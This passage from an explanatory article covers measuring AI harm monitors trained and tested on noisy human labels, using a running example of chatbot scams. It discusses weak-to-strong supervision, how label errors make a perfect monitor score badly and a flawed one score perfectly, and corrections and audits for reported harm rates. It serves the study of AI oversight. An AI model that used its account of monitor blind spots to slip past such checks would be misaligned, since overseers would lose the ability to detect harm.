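The bigger obstacle for rare harms is finding *m* and *f*. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know these error rates the bottleneck in using such corrections, and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. To measure how many scams the panel misses, the company needs conversations it already knows are scams. It takes about 100 of them to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within six percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 scams means carefully checking about 100,000 random conversations, as many as the panel originally labelled. The company could instead use scams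 that victims reported, but the panel may find those easier to recognise than other scams.

Guessing the label error rates is risky. Van Rooyen and Williamson warn that a correction based on the wrong rates can make the worse of two classifiers appear better.

Menon and colleagues propose estimating these rates from the imperfect labels alone. A monitor that accurately predicts the example panel's labels will never give a score above 0.9 or below 0.01, because the panel labels even definite scams "harmless" 10% of the time and even innocent conversations "harmful" 1% of the time. The company can therefore estimate the miss rate as one minus the highest score, and the false-positive rate as the lowest score.

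This works only if some conversations are certain to be scams and others certain to be harmless, given what the monitor can see. If the text never fully reveals the user's intentions, so that even the most suspicious conversations are only 50% likely to be scams, the highest score will be 0.455. The company would conclude that the panel misses more than half of all scams, when it really misses a tenth. Without such an assumption, the problem has no general solution, as the title of *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states.

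Using the 99th percentile of the scores instead of the maximum, as Menon and colleagues suggest, keeps one outlier from distorting the estimate, but it can fail when harms are rare. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, the conversation at the 99th percentile is probably harmless, and its score doesn't help estimate how many scams the panel misses.

### Students that outperform their teachers

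A monitor can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learned from. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, using pairs of language models. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the people. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that they trained a GPT-4-level model only on the predictions of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model did better than the weaker one and recovered a substantial part of the difference between them.

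Researchers usually report the result as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, the gap recovered is 0.5.

Later papers have proposed several explanations. The student may be able to represent things that the teacher can't, its training may discourage it from fitting every detail of the labels, or the researchers may stop the training before it has learned the teacher's mistakes. Each explanation requires the correct pattern to be easier to learn than the errors. This is plausible if the errors are scattered, but less so if the teacher applies a simple wrong rule such as "cryptocurrency means fraud". According to *Trust Functions* (2026), the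 teacher's errors can pass to the student and often grow when the data changes. The paper's remedy is to train a second model to predict which of the teacher's labels are reliable, and to discard the rest. Experts still have to supply the small set of correct labels that the second model learns from.

Measured results have improved a lot since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Within five days, the agents found a method that recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

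The best method also worked on maths and coding problems, while another promising one worked on maths but not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top-performing methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge.

For new harms, how the agents found their methods matters more than the 0.97. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on correct answers they never saw. A company with no correct labels for a new harm couldn't compute that score, so it couldn't tell a method that recovers 0.97 of the gap from one that recovers nothing.

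### A perfect monitor with a bad score

The same imperfect labels cause different problems in a test. Suppose a perfect monitor gives all 100 scams a score of 1 and all 99,900 harmless conversations a score of 0. The company tests it against the panel's labels by calculating the AUC, which is the probability that a random conversation the panel labelled harmful scores higher than a random one it labelled harmless, with ties counting as half.

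- The first conversation is a scam and the second is harmless in 8.3% of cases. The monitor ranks them as the panel did, so these count fully and add 0.083.
- The first is harmless and the second is a scam in about 0.01% of cases. These add nothing.
- Both are harmless, or both are scams, in the remaining 91.7%. These are ties, and they add 0.459.

The AUC is 0.54, hardly better than the 0.5 that a monitor would get by guessing. Menon and colleagues give a general formula. If *α* is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and *β* is the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong:

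measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

In the example, α is 0.917 and β is 0.0001, so the formula gives a monitor with a true AUC of 0.9 a measured score of 0.533, only 0.008 less than the perfect monitor's. With 1,089 "harmful" labels, chance alone can move a score by about that much. If the errors are random, the better monitor will still score higher on average, but the company may need a far larger test to detect the difference.

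On the synthetic set, where a fifth of the conversations are scams, the same panel's labels would give the perfect monitor an AUC of 0.97. Labels good enough for a test set where harm is common can therefore be almost useless for a test on real traffic. The improvement that takes the least work is again to have a senior expert reread everything the panel labelled harmful. Removing the 999 false alarms would raise the perfect monitor's AUC above 0.999, even if nobody found the ten missed scams.

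### A flawed monitor with a perfect score

Label errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the panel's errors are systematic, a second monitor may learn to copy them exactly. It then flags the 90 familiar scams and all 999 honest conversations about cryptocurrency, and misses the ten scams of a new kind. The company tests it on another 100,000 conversations with the same mix, which the same panel labelled with the same systematic errors, so the test counts the monitor's mistakes as correct.

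| | Perfect monitor | Monitor that copies the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against the panel's labels | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| True AUC | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Precision against the panel's labels | 90% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 8% |
| Sensitivity against the panel's labels | 8% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 90% |

A company that trusted this test would choose the second monitor and reject the perfect one. Keeping the test items out of the training set does not prevent this, because the two sets contain the same mistake. The company needs test labels from people who didn't label the training set, preferably people with a different background or more evidence, such as bank records.

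Many published scores have this weakness to some degree. One is the harmful-advice classifier's 96%, because the same pool of experts graded the training and test replies. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in their own study, where one AI judge labelled everything. They had two people check 1,050 of its labels. The judge labelled 163 of these replies harmful, the first person 161 and the second only 103. The reported agreement rates imply that the first person agreed with about 138 of the judge's 163 "harmful" labels and the second with about 94. On these replies, a monitor that copied the judge perfectly would have a precision of 100% against the judge's labels, about 85% against the first person's and about 58% against the second's.

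### When a test finds no errors

A test can have perfect labels and still be too small. If a monitor wrongly flags a share *r* of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* of them is:

(1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−r × n) when r is small

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate. The chance falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. After *n* trials without an error, one can therefore be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

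The nuclear classifier from Anthropic and the NNSA flagged none of the harmless prompts in its test. There were probably about 80 of them, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3/80, or almost 4%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 37,500 of every million harmless conversations. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the agency would have needed 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%.

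Even then, the rule would apply only to prompts like those in the test. It assumes the company draws test items at random from the conversations it cares about, but synthetic prompts are not a random sample of what users write. The false alarms over news from the Middle East came from a kind of conversation that a test set written months earlier could easily have left out.

### Correcting a reported harm rate

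Companies and researchers also use labels to report how common a harm is. The panel flagged 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, so a careless report would put the harm rate at 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against reporting such raw rates when an AI system does the grading, and the argument is the same for human graders. The raw rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

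raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (raw rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.089% / 0.89, which gives the correct answer of 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which the company has to estimate. The usual method, described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is to run the grader on a smaller set of items with known labels and count its mistakes. Here is what happens if the estimate is slightly off.

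| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

If the company assumes a false-positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected harm rate is negative, which is impossible. An error in the panel's sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. To measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to rule out a harm rate of zero, the company would need about 48,000 conversations that it knew to be harmless.

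*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, and sets any negative result to zero. This avoids reporting an impossible rate, but in a harm report a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there is no harm. The AI grader had wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The researchers account for this uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different error rates and reporting the range of results. A company should do the same for a harm rate, and say so if the range includes zero.

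The correction can also fail because the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when the denominator, the difference between the grader's flag rates on harmful and harmless items, is small. A grader who flags 40% of harmful items and 30% of harmless ones has a difference of only 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. The panel in the example has a difference of 0.89, which is large enough to avoid this problem, but its correction is still unreliable because the harm rate is smaller than the uncertainty in the panel's false-alarm rate.

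Error rates can also change over time. Suppose a cryptocurrency crash leads many honest people to ask about their losses, and the panel's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. The panel would then flag about 1,289 conversations instead of 1,089. If the company still assumed a rate of 1%, its corrected figure would rise from 0.10% to 0.32%, and it would report that scams had more than tripled even though their number had not changed.

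A raw rate can also be too low, which happens when the harmful items a grader misses outnumber the harmless ones it wrongly flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, a range the paper gives as a rough illustration. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula can recover a harm rate from its results there.

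Another method avoids guessing the error rates. Experts carefully label a random sample, and the company adjusts their result by comparing how often the monitor flags that sample with how often it flags everything:

harm rate = rate in the sample + λ × (monitor's flag rate overall − its flag rate in the sample)

The number *λ* (lambda) reflects how closely the monitor's flags follow the experts' labels. The adjustment makes the estimate much less uncertain if the monitor is accurate and the harm is common. For the rare scams in the example, where 92% of the flags are wrong, the adjustment would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 7%, so the company would do better to read the flagged conversations.

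### Reviewing only the flagged items

At many companies, a monitor flags some conversations, staff read them, and the company reports the ones they confirm. If the monitor makes the same errors as the panel, staff will read 1,089 conversations, reject 999 and confirm 90. The reported rate will be 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%.

This works well only because the monitor catches 90% of the scams. If it caught 20%, the staff would confirm 20 and the company would report 0.02%. In both cases the staff see a pile of flagged conversations and correctly sort the real scams from the false alarms, and nothing in the pile shows how many scams are missing from it. The reported rate is really:

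reported rate = true rate × monitor's sensitivity

A better monitor can therefore make the harm appear to grow. If the company retrains its monitor and raises its sensitivity from 20% to 90%, it will report 4.5 times as many scams even if their number hasn't changed. If scammers change their wording and the monitor misses more scams, the company will report a decline.

The same gap affects the next round of training. The staff's verdicts are good labels, so the company will want to train on them, but they cover only conversations that the old monitor flagged. If the company labels everything else "harmless", the new monitor will learn to miss the same scams.

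The remedy is a random audit, in which experts also read some of the conversations that the monitor did not flag, without knowing which ones it flagged. In the example, ten of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are scams. If the experts read 1,000 of these at random, they have a 90% chance of finding no scams. If they find none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 297, could still be scams, so the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten scams, the experts would have to read about 25,600 unflagged conversations.

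Even a few mistakes in a small audit can badly distort the estimate of missed scams. If the auditors wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, they will report about ten missed scams in a sample of 1,000 that probably contains none. Scaled up to all the unflagged conversations, that gives an estimate of 989 missed scams when the true number is ten. A second expert therefore has to check every supposed miss before the company counts it.

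The company can learn more from the same amount of reading if it samples some conversations more heavily than others. Suppose the experts can read 2,000 conversations. They read 1,000 of the 2,000 that scored just below the threshold, and 1,000 of the other 96,911. Each scam they find in the first group stands for two, and each one in the second group stands for about 97. If they find four in the first group and none in the second, the best estimate is eight missed scams. But the second group could still contain up to about 290, which would be the scams the monitor is worst at detecting.

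Reports from outside can narrow that range at a much lower cost. If complaints from 40 fraud victims lead back to conversations with the chatbot, and the monitor had flagged only ten of those conversations, its sensitivity for such scams is about 25%. In that case, 90 confirmed scams probably mean about 360 in total. Victims report only the frauds they notice, though, so this estimate may not hold for scams that failed or that nobody has discovered yet.
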